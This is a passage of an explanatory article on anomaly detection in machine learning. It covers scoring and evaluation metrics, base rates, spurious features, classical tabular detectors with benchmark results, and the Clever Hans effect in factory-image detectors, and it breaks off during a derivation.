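# Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and How Spurious Features Make It Unreliable

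## What an anomaly detector does and what a spurious feature is

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding observations that do not fit what is normal in some setting. Banks run it on card payments, network operators on login attempts, manufacturers on photographs of finished parts and hospitals on scans. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Someone has to supply that concept, which is hard to specify, and many failures occur because the training data reflected a different concept from the one the user had in mind.

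### Scores, thresholds and training data

A detector gives each input a number, the anomaly score, which is higher the more unusual the input is, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In the probabilistic version that Ruff and colleagues set out, normal inputs follow a distribution with density $p^+(x)$, and the anomalies are the inputs in its thinly populated regions,

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\},$$

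for some small $\tau$. Outside a few settings, such as those that known laws of physics govern, nobody knows $p^+$, so the detector has to estimate it from examples. Given an estimate $\hat p$, a natural score is $s(x) = -\log \hat p(x)$, which is large where the density is low.

Many detectors do not compute a density. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) divides the common methods into density-based models, reconstruction-based models (which compress an input, rebuild it and score the error) and boundary-based models (which fit an envelope around the normal data and flag whatever falls outside). Other detectors measure the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training set. All of these methods produce a score that ranks inputs from ordinary to strange.

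An engineer can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of the scores of inputs presumed to be normal fall below it. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs. Missing an anomaly is the worse error in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, while a false alarm is worse when a system monitors a large stream of events all day.

Training an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous inputs is difficult because anomalies are scarce, expensive to label and unlike each other. According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), factories usually train defect detectors without labels because defects are infrequent and varied, and next month's may look like none of last month's. The usual training set is therefore unlabelled data that the engineer assumes to be mostly normal. Ruff and colleagues write its distribution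 as a mixture, $(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{P}^+ + \eta\,\mathbb{P}^-$, where $\mathbb{P}^+$ produces normal inputs, $\mathbb{P}^-$ produces anomalies and $\eta$ is the contamination rate. The larger $\eta$ is, the more the detector learns to accept anomalies as normal. Training data certified to contain only normal inputs exist but are rare.

### One task under several names

The literature uses at least four other names for anomaly detection or closely related problems. Outlier detection finds the members of a complete dataset that do not match the majority, without a separate training set. Novelty detection learns from data assumed to be normal, then looks for new inputs that belong to no category seen in training. One-class classification learns to recognise the only class for which it has examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats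 it as the limiting case of rejecting unknown classes, in which only one class is known. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually starts from a classifier with several known classes and has to reject inputs that belong to none of them, without reducing the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

Ruff and colleagues use cats to distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Users study anomalies, delete outliers as noise and update their models for novelties. Ruff and colleagues then drop these distinctions because the methods for finding points in low-probability regions are essentially the same for all three, which is the main reason the words are so often used interchangeably. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point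 out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a rare member of the training distribution is an outlier even though the distribution has not shifted, so a point in a low-density region does not necessarily come from a new source of data.

A more useful division is by what has changed. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separate semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but their classes stay the same. Their running example is a detector for anything that is not a hot dog. A photograph of a steak is a semantic shift. A pencil sketch of a hot dog is a covariate shift, and whether it should set off an alarm depends on what the detector is for. OOD researchers mostly want alarms for semantic shift only, since a good classifier should be able to handle a sketch.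 Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, a model may have to refuse any input that deviates at all from its training data. Neither policy suits industrial inspection, where a scratch and a change of lamp are both covariate shifts but only the scratch should set off an alarm.

### AUROC, FPR95 and a trap in the vocabulary

Suppose a detector scores ten test inputs, six normal and four anomalous, and the scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

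| Anomaly score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True status | normal | normal | normal | normal | anomaly | normal | anomaly | normal | anomaly | anomaly |

The most common summary of such a result is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Here, six normal inputs and four anomalies make 24 pairs. The anomaly at 5 outscores four normal inputs, the one at 7 outscores five, and those at 9 and 10 outscore all six. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

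FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of normal inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only six normal inputs, the detector has to accept all six to reach 95%, so the threshold sits just above 8. The anomalies at 5 and 7 fall below it, which makes FPR95 2 out of 4, or 50%. The measure is sensitive to the highest-scoring normal inputs. If the normal input at 8 had scored 6.5, FPR95 would have halved to 25%, while AUROC would have risen only to 91.7%.

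FPR stands for "false positive rate", but its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. Yang and colleagues describe detectors whose score measures confidence that an input is normal, and they count normal inputs as the positives. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) does the same. A false positive is then a missed anomaly, one that the detector accepted as normal. In intrusion detection and most other work on anomalies, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm. Reversing both the labels and the scores doesn't change AUROC, because the same pairs are still ranked correctly, but it does change FPR95. If anomalies had been the positives in the table, the threshold would have had to catch 95% of them, which here means all four. The normal inputs at 6 and 8 would then have been false positives, giving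 a rate of 2 out of 6, or 33%, from the same ten scores. The terms "missed anomaly" and "false alarm" mean the same thing under both conventions.

### The base rate

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common anomalies are, and test sets usually contain far more of them than the world does. Take a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs, which is exactly what an FPR95 of 5% amounts to and would look excellent in a results table. Let 1 input in 1,000 be an anomaly. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 anomalies, of which the detector catches 95, and 99,900 normal inputs, of which it flags 4,995. By Bayes' theorem,

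$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019.$$

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. Even if the detector caught every anomaly, only 100 of its 5,095 alarms would be real, which is still under 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would make nearly half of the alarms real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day, grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, with two real intrusions among them. If one benign event in 1,000 triggers an alarm, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch every intrusion and flag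 only one benign event in 100,000. Axelsson acknowledged that the traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds as long as attacks are rare. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he added that studies of operators in power stations and similar plants suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) complained that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate must be.

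The base rate also explains why irrelevant features can do so much damage. If a new camera pushes 1% of normal inputs over the threshold, the detector will raise 999 false alarms alongside 95 real ones.

### Core and spurious features

In the standard example, a classifier has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds are on water and most of the landbirds are on land. The shape of the beak, the feet and the plumage are core features because they make a bird what it is. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training set without defining it; a landbird photographed in front of a lake is still a landbird. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) lists colour, texture and background as typical spurious features.

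According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the correlation behind a spurious feature either exists in the world, as with ducks and ponds, or comes from the way people collected the data, as when one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed each of them. The survey also notes that the task decides which features are core. When the task is to sort pictures by habitat, for example, the water is the core feature and the beak is spurious. This dependence on the task matters even more for detectors than for classifiers.

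Ming and colleagues write an input as $x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$, where $z_{\text{inv}}$ is the core features (which they call invariant), $z_e$ is the features of the environment, and $\tau$ is the process that turns the two into pixels. A boat on a lake combines a familiar $z_e$ with core features from no known class. They call this a spurious OOD input, the kind they studied in their Waterbirds experiments. A cat in a living room is a conventional OOD input, because both its core features and its environment are unfamiliar.

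A detector that relies on the background can both miss anomalies and raise false alarms. It may accept the boat because the water looks normal, or flag an ordinary duck because the duck is standing in a car park. Flagging the duck is a false alarm at least for a user who cares about the bird and not the background.

A detector can give the right verdict on the basis of the wrong features. Kauffmann and colleagues name such detectors after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans repeatedly answered correctly, but investigators found that he was reading small involuntary movements of the people around him. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts that his trainer did not know he was giving any cues, and that Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Suppose a detector flags every broken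 bottle in the test set, but does so because of a speck in the corner of each photograph of one. Its AUROC is perfect, so the fault can be found only by checking which pixels raised the score, for instance with an explanation heatmap. The detector will fail as soon as the speck and the breakage no longer occur together.

### Why normal data cannot settle which features matter

Classifiers take shortcuts too. According to the survey of shortcuts, this is because a background may be easier to learn than a beak, or less noisy. But a classifier's labels contain at least some evidence against the shortcut. If the training set includes a few waterbirds on land, a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies them, and training can penalise it for that. With enough such pictures, relying on the background no longer helps the classifier reduce its training errors.

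A detector trained only on normal inputs has no counterpart to those mistakes. Imagine a training set of waterbirds on water, and let $d_c$ and $d_b$ measure how far an input lies from the training average in its bird-like features and in its background, in standard deviations. A simple anomaly score is

$$s = w_c\, d_c^2 + w_b\, d_b^2.$$

Suppose the boat on the lake has $d_c = 4$ and $d_b = 0$, and the duck in the car park has $d_c = 0$ and $d_b = 4$. With both weights equal to 1, each scores 16. With $w_b = 0$, the boat still scores 16 and the duck scores 0. With $w_c = 0$, the boat scores 0 and the duck scores 16. The training photographs get unremarkable scores under all three settings, so we cannot use the training set to choose between them. "Unusual" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the weights, which amounts to choosing the features.

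More varied normal data helps with part of this problem. Adding pictures of ducks in car parks to the training set widens the spread of normal backgrounds, so a car park is no longer four standard deviations away. But this only helps with features that vary in the training set. If every training picture came from the same camera, the detector cannot learn from them whether a picture from a new camera should count as an anomaly.

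A detector that simply flags whatever has low density still depends on a choice of features, and whoever picks the representation makes that choice. Ruff and colleagues observe that classical methods of this kind assume anomalies are spread evenly over the data space. An even spread over pixel values is very different from an even spread over kinds of animal. In raw pixels, a white cat can be closer to a dog than to other cats, and a shared background can make two pictures similar even though the objects in them have nothing in common.

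Class labels, which OOD detectors can use, narrow the choice of features but do not settle it. They teach a model the features that separate the known classes from one another, and Li and colleagues argue that training a model to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Adding some example anomalies to the training data supplies part of the missing information if they resemble the anomalies that turn up later. Kauffmann and colleagues doubt that anyone can assemble a representative set of anomalies, and they argue that a score on a few labelled outliers can therefore badly overstate or understate how good a detector is.

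The ten cases cover the main families of methods. The tabular case applies distance-based detectors to data with irrelevant columns. The factory case uses kernel density estimates, autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their input) and deep one-class models to look for defects. The next case uses deep generative models to score images by likelihood. The Waterbirds case concerns post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained classifier, and the case after it covers attempts to repair them. The next two cases cover one-class detectors that raise false alarms over style and group, and post-hoc detectors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last three cover anomaly-based intrusion detection in network traffic, learned detectors compared with trivial rules on time series, and text detectors that use the outputs and internal features of language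 models.

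## Tabular data: when irrelevant columns hide an anomaly

Each row of a table is an input and each column is a feature, so choosing which features count as unusual means choosing columns. A bank's table of card payments might have a hundred columns, but a particular fraud might cause unusual values in only one or two of them. Four detectors that predate deep learning are still the usual starting point for such data. Each has a fixed rule for weighting the columns, so choosing a detector also means choosing its rule.

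### Four classical detectors

The k-nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) stores the training rows and scores a new row $x$ by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them, $x_{(k)}$:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - y_j)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of columns. With $k = 1$, a single stray training row close to an anomaly would make the anomaly look normal, so users generally take a larger $k$. The sum includes every column in proportion to how much it varies. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its share of the squared distance by a million. Users therefore rescale the columns to equal variance, which gives an irrelevant column exactly the same weight as a relevant one.

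The same distance can be ordinary in one part of a table and odd in another. Suppose one group of customers has payments that lie about 0.1 apart, and another group has payments about 1 apart. A row 0.5 away from the tight group is out of place, yet kNN gives it a lower score than the ordinary rows of the loose group. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares each row with its own neighbours instead. Let $d_k(B)$ be the distance from row $B$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(A)$ the $k$ nearest neighbours of row $A$. The reachability distance of $A$ from $B$ is

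$$r_k(A,B) = \max\{d_k(B),\ \lVert A - B \rVert\},$$

which keeps chance near-coincidences from distorting the result. The local density of $A$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance, and LOF is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to that of $A$:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(A) = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} r_k(A,B)\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(B)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(A)}.$$

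The row near the tight group has a density of about 2 and its neighbours have a density of about 10, so its LOF is about 5. Ordinary rows in both groups score about 1. LOF corrects for uneven density, but it uses the same distances as kNN, so it weights the columns the same way.

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2008, does without distances. It draws a small random sample of rows, usually 256, and picks one column at random. It then picks a random value between the smallest and largest in that column and splits the sample there. It repeats this within each part until every row is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit, which is eight splits for 256 rows. An outlying row usually ends up alone after few splits. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits on the way to $x$ over many trees (with a correction where the depth limit left several rows together), the score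 is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(m)}, \qquad c(m) = 2H_{m-1} - \frac{2(m-1)}{m},$$

where $m$ is the sample size and $H_i = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$. The constant $c(m)$ is the average path length in a random tree. For 256 rows it is about 10.2, so a row with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5 and a row with an average path of 5 scores 0.71. Every column has the same chance of selection whatever its units. Because each split uses a single column, the forest responds mainly to extreme single values. It has trouble with a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg, since neither figure is extreme on its own.

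The one-class support vector machine, from Schölkopf and colleagues in 2001, fits a boundary around the training rows. It measures the similarity of two rows with a kernel, usually $K(x,y) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical rows and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel equals the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ of the two rows after a mapping $\phi$ into a larger space. In that space the method looks for the plane that separates the $n$ training rows from the origin by the widest margin:

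$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ lets training row $i$ fall on the wrong side with a penalty, and $\nu$ caps the share of rows that may do so. The anomaly score is $s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$, which is positive outside the boundary. Only training rows on or beyond the boundary get a weight $\alpha_i$ above zero, whereas a kernel density estimate weights all training rows equally. Since this kernel depends only on the distance between rows, the one-class support vector machine's score also depends on every column.

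### How 99 columns bury a deviation

Suppose the columns are independent and the values of normal rows in each column follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An anomaly has the value 4 in one column. It is easy to spot using that column alone, because only about 1 normal row in 16,000 has a value that far from 0.

Suppose the data also has 99 columns unrelated to the anomaly. Each adds 1, on average, to every row's squared distance from the mean, so normal rows now average 100 and the anomaly averages $16 + 99 = 115$. The squared distances of normal rows follow a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. The anomaly's average is therefore about one standard deviation above that of normal rows, and one normal row in seven scores higher than 115. The AUROC drops from 99.99% to about 77%.

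For an anomaly $a$ standard deviations out in one of $d$ columns, the gap between the anomaly and the average normal row, in standard deviations of the score, is

$$\frac{a^2 - 1}{\sqrt{2d}}.$$

With $a = 4$, this is 3.4 for ten columns, 1.1 for a hundred and 0.3 for a thousand. In the hundred-column table, the anomaly would have to be 6.6 standard deviations from its column's mean, instead of 4, to be three standard deviations away from the normal rows.

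Distances between rows behave much like distances from the mean. The squared distance averages 200 between two normal rows and 215 between the anomaly and a normal row. The ratio of the distances is $\sqrt{215/200} \approx 1.04$, so the anomaly's LOF would be roughly 1.04, barely above the 1 of an ordinary row. For the one-class support vector machine with $\gamma = 1/100$, the typical similarity is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ between two normal rows and $e^{-2.15} \approx 0.12$ between the anomaly and a normal row.

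Isolation forest misses the anomaly for a different reason. In a sample of 256 rows, the other 255 values in the relevant column usually run from about −2.8 to 2.8, so a random split between −2.8 and 4 isolates the anomaly about one time in six. With 100 columns, each split must also pick the right column by chance, and the probability of isolating the anomaly at the first split falls below 1 in 500. The probability that any of the eight splits on the anomaly's path uses that column is $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\%$. In about 92 trees out of 100, the value of 4 therefore has no effect on the path. Growing more trees makes the average path length steadier but doesn't change that share. Some normal rows also get short paths by chance, since about 24% of them have a value beyond 3 standard deviations in at least one of the 100 columns.

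The 99 columns hide the anomaly just by varying. They correlate with nothing, so they are not spurious in the way that water is for waterbirds. The example is an extreme case, since real columns overlap in what they measure and many real anomalies affect several of them.

### ADBench and a rerun of its noise test

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets and, as part of the comparison, tested the effect of adding irrelevant columns to real tables. Fourteen algorithms used no labels, seven used labels for some of the anomalies, and nine were ordinary classifiers. To make each irrelevant column, the researchers picked a real column at random and generated uniform random numbers between the real column's minimum and maximum. They raised the share of irrelevant columns in steps up to 50%.

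At 50%, even the worst-affected classifier lost at most 5% of its AUROC, while detectors with no labels or partial labels lost up to 10%. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to feature selection, since a classifier that sees labels can learn to ignore a useless column. The comparison favors methods that use labels, because here they had the label of every training anomaly, which users rarely have. The test was also much milder than the dilution example, since doubling the number of columns with noise shrinks the gap in the formula above only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

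Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise test on 46 of these datasets in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, which proposes a new detector. They used the real normal rows as a model for generating data and injected four types of synthetic anomaly. Global anomalies lie far from everything, clustered anomalies lie far from the normal rows but close to each other, dependency anomalies have ordinary values in unusual combinations, and local anomalies are out of place only relative to their neighbourhood. The table gives AUROC in percent and includes two more detectors. HBOS adds up how rare each value is in a histogram of its own column, and SOD is a subspace method.

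| Detector | Global | Clustered | Dependency | Average of all four types | Same average at 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 99.9 | 83.5 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| LOF | 91.6 | 44.7 | 87.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Isolation forest | 99.7 | 96.9 | 78.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| One-class support vector machine | 98.7 | 95.6 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| HBOS | 99.3 | 97.0 | 60.0 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| SOD | 98.9 | 75.8 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 85.2 |

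The type of anomaly matters more here than the noise. LOF does worse than chance on clustered anomalies, presumably because their nearest neighbours are other anomalies in an equally dense region. Isolation forest and HBOS, which work column by column, do well on clustered anomalies and poorly on unusual combinations of values.

At 50% noise, kNN fell to 87.2% and isolation forest to 87.1%, each losing just under four points. The detector proposed by Kar and colleagues scored highest without noise, at 92.1%, but fell to 85.2% at 50% noise. Oddly, kNN and LOF improved slightly at 25% noise, possibly because random columns push clustered anomalies apart, so that they no longer make one another look normal.

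HBOS's score barely changed even at 50% noise, where it was 85.5%, but it probably helped that the noise was uniform. A uniform column has a flat histogram, so it adds nearly the same amount to every row's anomaly score and barely changes the ranking. Irrelevant columns with a bell-shaped distribution would change the ranking more, because they would raise the scores of rows with values in the tails.

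### Thousands of tables and pretrained detectors

In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) question whether ADBench contains enough anomalies of the kind that irrelevant columns can hide. They note that three of the best detectors on it share an assumption. One is plain kNN. Another, based on diffusion models, ranks rows exactly as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours does. The third was trained on synthetic outliers made by inflating the variance of Gaussian data. From this they infer that ADBench's anomalies mostly resemble Gaussian noise and stand out in many columns at once. This evidence is indirect, because it is based on which methods perform best and not on a count of the columns in which each anomaly deviates. They also point out that nearly half of ADBench's datasets have fewer than 20 columns, and the dilution formula predicts little harm in tables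 that narrow.

Their replacement has 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, the anomalies are real events such as faults and frauds. Another 856 come from classification tables whose largest class is treated as normal, and the remaining 800 are synthetic. Isolation forest does badly on this larger collection, with an average rank of 9.6 among 14 detectors, compared with 6.7 for kNN and 6.2 for LOF. The ranks are based on AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against recall (the share of anomalies caught). OutFormer, a pretrained detector from the same research group, has the best average rank, 4.8.

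*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes OutFormer, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on about 1.5 million synthetic tables with labelled outliers. Given normal rows from a new table as context, it scores the rows to be judged in one pass, without further training. On more than 1,500 real datasets, its lead over every rival was statistically significant by AUPRC. By AUROC, however, its average rank was 5.1 against 5.4 for kNN, and the difference was not significant.

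In an experiment close to the dilution example, Ding and colleagues generated tables whose outliers have inflated variance in only some columns. On these tables, kNN had an AUROC of 86.4% and isolation forest 74.2%. A smaller pretrained detector reached 94.1% when trained on tables of the same kind. When trained instead on any one of four other kinds of synthetic table and outlier, the same design scored between 74.8% and 83.1%, always below kNN. Pretraining therefore helps detect outliers that show in only some columns, provided the training tables include such outliers. For this reason, OutFormer trains on all five kinds. It also averages its scores over 50 random selections of rows and columns, which improved its results, though the ablation does not separate the effect of selecting columns from that of selecting rows.

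### What the remedies assume about the next anomaly

Han and colleagues recommend unsupervised feature selection as an immediate remedy for irrelevant columns. Dropping the 99 useless columns would restore the anomaly, but without labels we need another way to identify them. Liu, Ting and Zhou used kurtosis, the average fourth power of a column's standardised values, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when the tails are heavy. Suppose the training table has 1,000 rows and ten of them have the value 4 in the relevant column. The column's kurtosis is then about 4.1, which stands out from 3 because the sampling error is only roughly 0.15. With one such row the kurtosis is about 3.16, which chance would often produce among 100 columns. If the training rows contain no anomalies, the relevant column looks like any other. This kind of selection assumes that the training data already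 contain a fair number of anomalies and that future ones will deviate in the same columns.

Subspace methods keep all the columns but look for anomalies in small groups of them. A simple version runs a detector on random groups and averages the results. Averaging achieves nothing if the detector uses squared distance from the mean, because the average over random groups of ten columns is the full squared distance divided by ten. Taking each row's most extreme result works far better. If the detector checks every column separately and keeps the largest deviation, only about 1 normal row in 160 reaches 4 standard deviations in any of the 100 columns, so the anomaly is visible again. That is still a hundred times as many normal rows as would reach 4 standard deviations if the detector checked only the relevant column.

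Searching for anomalies that show only in combinations of columns produces many more false alarms. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 columns, and a normal row has, on average, 1.7 pairs in which its squared distance exceeds 16. Subspace methods also assume that anomalies are confined to a few columns. If every value in a row is shifted by one standard deviation, on top of its ordinary variation, the row's expected squared distance across all 100 columns is 200. That is seven standard deviations above the mean for normal rows, although hardly any of the values would look unusual on their own.

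SOD finds a row's neighbours, picks the columns in which those neighbours agree and measures how far the row departs from them in those columns. Despite this selection, it lost 2.5 points at 25% noise in the tests by Kar and colleagues, while kNN lost none. This is plausibly because SOD uses all the columns to find the neighbours, so irrelevant columns can lead it to the wrong neighbours before it picks any columns.

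A few labelled anomalies are often the most effective remedy. When only 1% of the training anomalies had labels, Han and colleagues found a median AUROC of 75.6% for methods designed for partial labels and 60.8% for ordinary classifiers. Even with so few labels, most of the partial-label methods beat the best detector that used none. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the ADBench researchers, finds that the specialised methods keep their lead only while labels are very scarce. On tabular data with 1% of anomalies labelled, the best of them, DevNet, had an AUPRC of 0.555, against 0.521 for CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier built from decision trees. At 10%, CatBoost led by 0.715 to 0.666. The paper also reports that general classifiers and pretrained tabular models do better than the specialised methods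 when the test data shift away from the training data.

Labels show which columns are unusual in the known anomalies, so they help only if the next anomaly is unusual in the same columns. In ADBench's synthetic tests, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unlabelled detector on local, global and dependency anomalies. They did better only on clustered anomalies, which resemble one another. Han and colleagues suggest that a partial set of labels cannot represent anomalies that each deviate in their own way, and may even bias the detector. If every labelled fraud in the bank's table involved an unusual amount, a classifier can learn to ignore the hour of payment and would then miss a fraud that is unusual only in its timing.

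## Factory images: defects flagged for the wrong reasons

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, and a crack in a bottle may change only a few hundred of them. The other values can hide the crack, just as irrelevant columns in a table can hide a fraud. They can also raise a cracked bottle's anomaly score for reasons unrelated to the crack. The detector is then right by luck, and its AUROC doesn't show this.

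Factory images are useful for checking whether a detector flags defects for the wrong reasons, because people have already outlined the defects. The machine-vision software company MVTec publishes MVTec AD, a collection of more than 5,000 photographs in 15 categories of objects and textures. Each category has defect-free training images and a test set of items with and without defects, with every defect marked pixel by pixel.

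### Three scores and how to trace them back to pixels

Kernel density estimation (KDE) centres a small bump of probability on every training image and adds the bumps up. The density at a new image $x$ is high if many of the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are close to it. With Gaussian bumps, the negative logarithm of the density gives, up to constants, the anomaly score

$$s_{\text{KDE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2},$$

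where $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. With very narrow bumps only the closest training image matters, and the score approaches the squared nearest-neighbour distance. With wide bumps all the training images count about equally.

An autoencoder squeezes an image through a narrow layer of a neural network and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it to rebuild normal images well and hope that it will fail on anything those images lacked. If $r(x)$ is the rebuilt image, the score is the reconstruction error

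$$s_{\text{auto}}(x) = \lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2.$$

A deep one-class model measures distance between features $\phi(x)$ that a neural network computes, instead of between pixels. Training moves the features of normal images towards a single point, here the origin, under a constraint that stops the network from sending every image there. The score is the squared distance from that point:

$$s_{\text{deep}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2.$$

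To see which pixels produce a score, Kauffmann and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the score as a fixed total and passes it back through the calculation one step at a time, giving each quantity a share in proportion to its contribution. For KDE, training image $j$ first gets a share $R_j$, most of which goes to the closest images, and pixel $i$ then gets a share of each $R_j$:

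$$R_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}}\; s(x), \qquad R_i = \sum_{j} \frac{(x_i - x_{ji})^2}{\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2}\; R_j.$$

If a test image differs from a training image by 3 at one pixel and by 1 at another, the squared differences are 9 and 1, so the first pixel gets 90% of that training image's share. For an autoencoder, each pixel simply gets its own squared reconstruction error. A deep one-class model needs more steps because its distance is between features. Inside the network, the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron goes back to the inputs $a_j$ that fed it, in proportion to input times weight:

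$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\; R_k.$$

In most layers the researchers gave positive contributions extra weight, which makes the resulting heatmaps steadier.

### High AUROC, poor heatmaps

Kauffmann and colleagues trained all three models on the 15 MVTec categories and on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of distortion. In MNIST-C, the undistorted digits count as normal. For MVTec, their deep one-class model used VGG-16, a network pretrained to classify photographs. They removed its last layer and rescaled the remaining 4,096 features so that normal images varied about equally in every direction.

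The match between a heatmap and the marked defect is their cosine similarity, which is 100% when the heatmap is proportional to the defect mask and 0% when the two do not overlap. The Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus this match. A score near 100 means the detector separates defective from defect-free items almost perfectly while its heatmaps miss the defects. The table shows each model's worst MVTec category and two results for the zipper, with the match calculated from the other two columns.

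| Model | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Match between heatmap and defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |

Heatmaps of individual images show which parts contributed to the anomaly score. On a plank with small perforations, the KDE heatmap highlighted the stripes of the grain and barely marked the perforations. A bottle photographed from above had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details around the outside. For a zipper that had come open, the deep model's score came mostly from the edge where the fabric met the white background.

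The deep model had the highest average AUROC over the 15 categories, at 87.9%, against 63.6% for KDE and 63.1% for the autoencoder. It also had the highest Clever Hans scores, so anyone choosing a detector by AUROC alone would have picked the one whose heatmaps were the most concerning.

### Causes in the structure of each model

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the Clever Hans effect in anomaly detectors mostly to the structure of the detectors, and they give a different cause for each one. For classifiers, the usual explanation is spurious correlations in the training data.

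For KDE, the cause is that distances in high-dimensional data become nearly equal. Let $d_j = \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2$ be the squared distance to training image $j$, and $\bar d$ the average of these distances. If every $\gamma(d_j - \bar d)$ is small, we can replace $e^{-t}$ with $1 - t$ in the score. The deviations from the average then cancel, which leaves

$$s_{\text{KDE}}(x) \approx \bar d - \frac{\log N}{\gamma} = \lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

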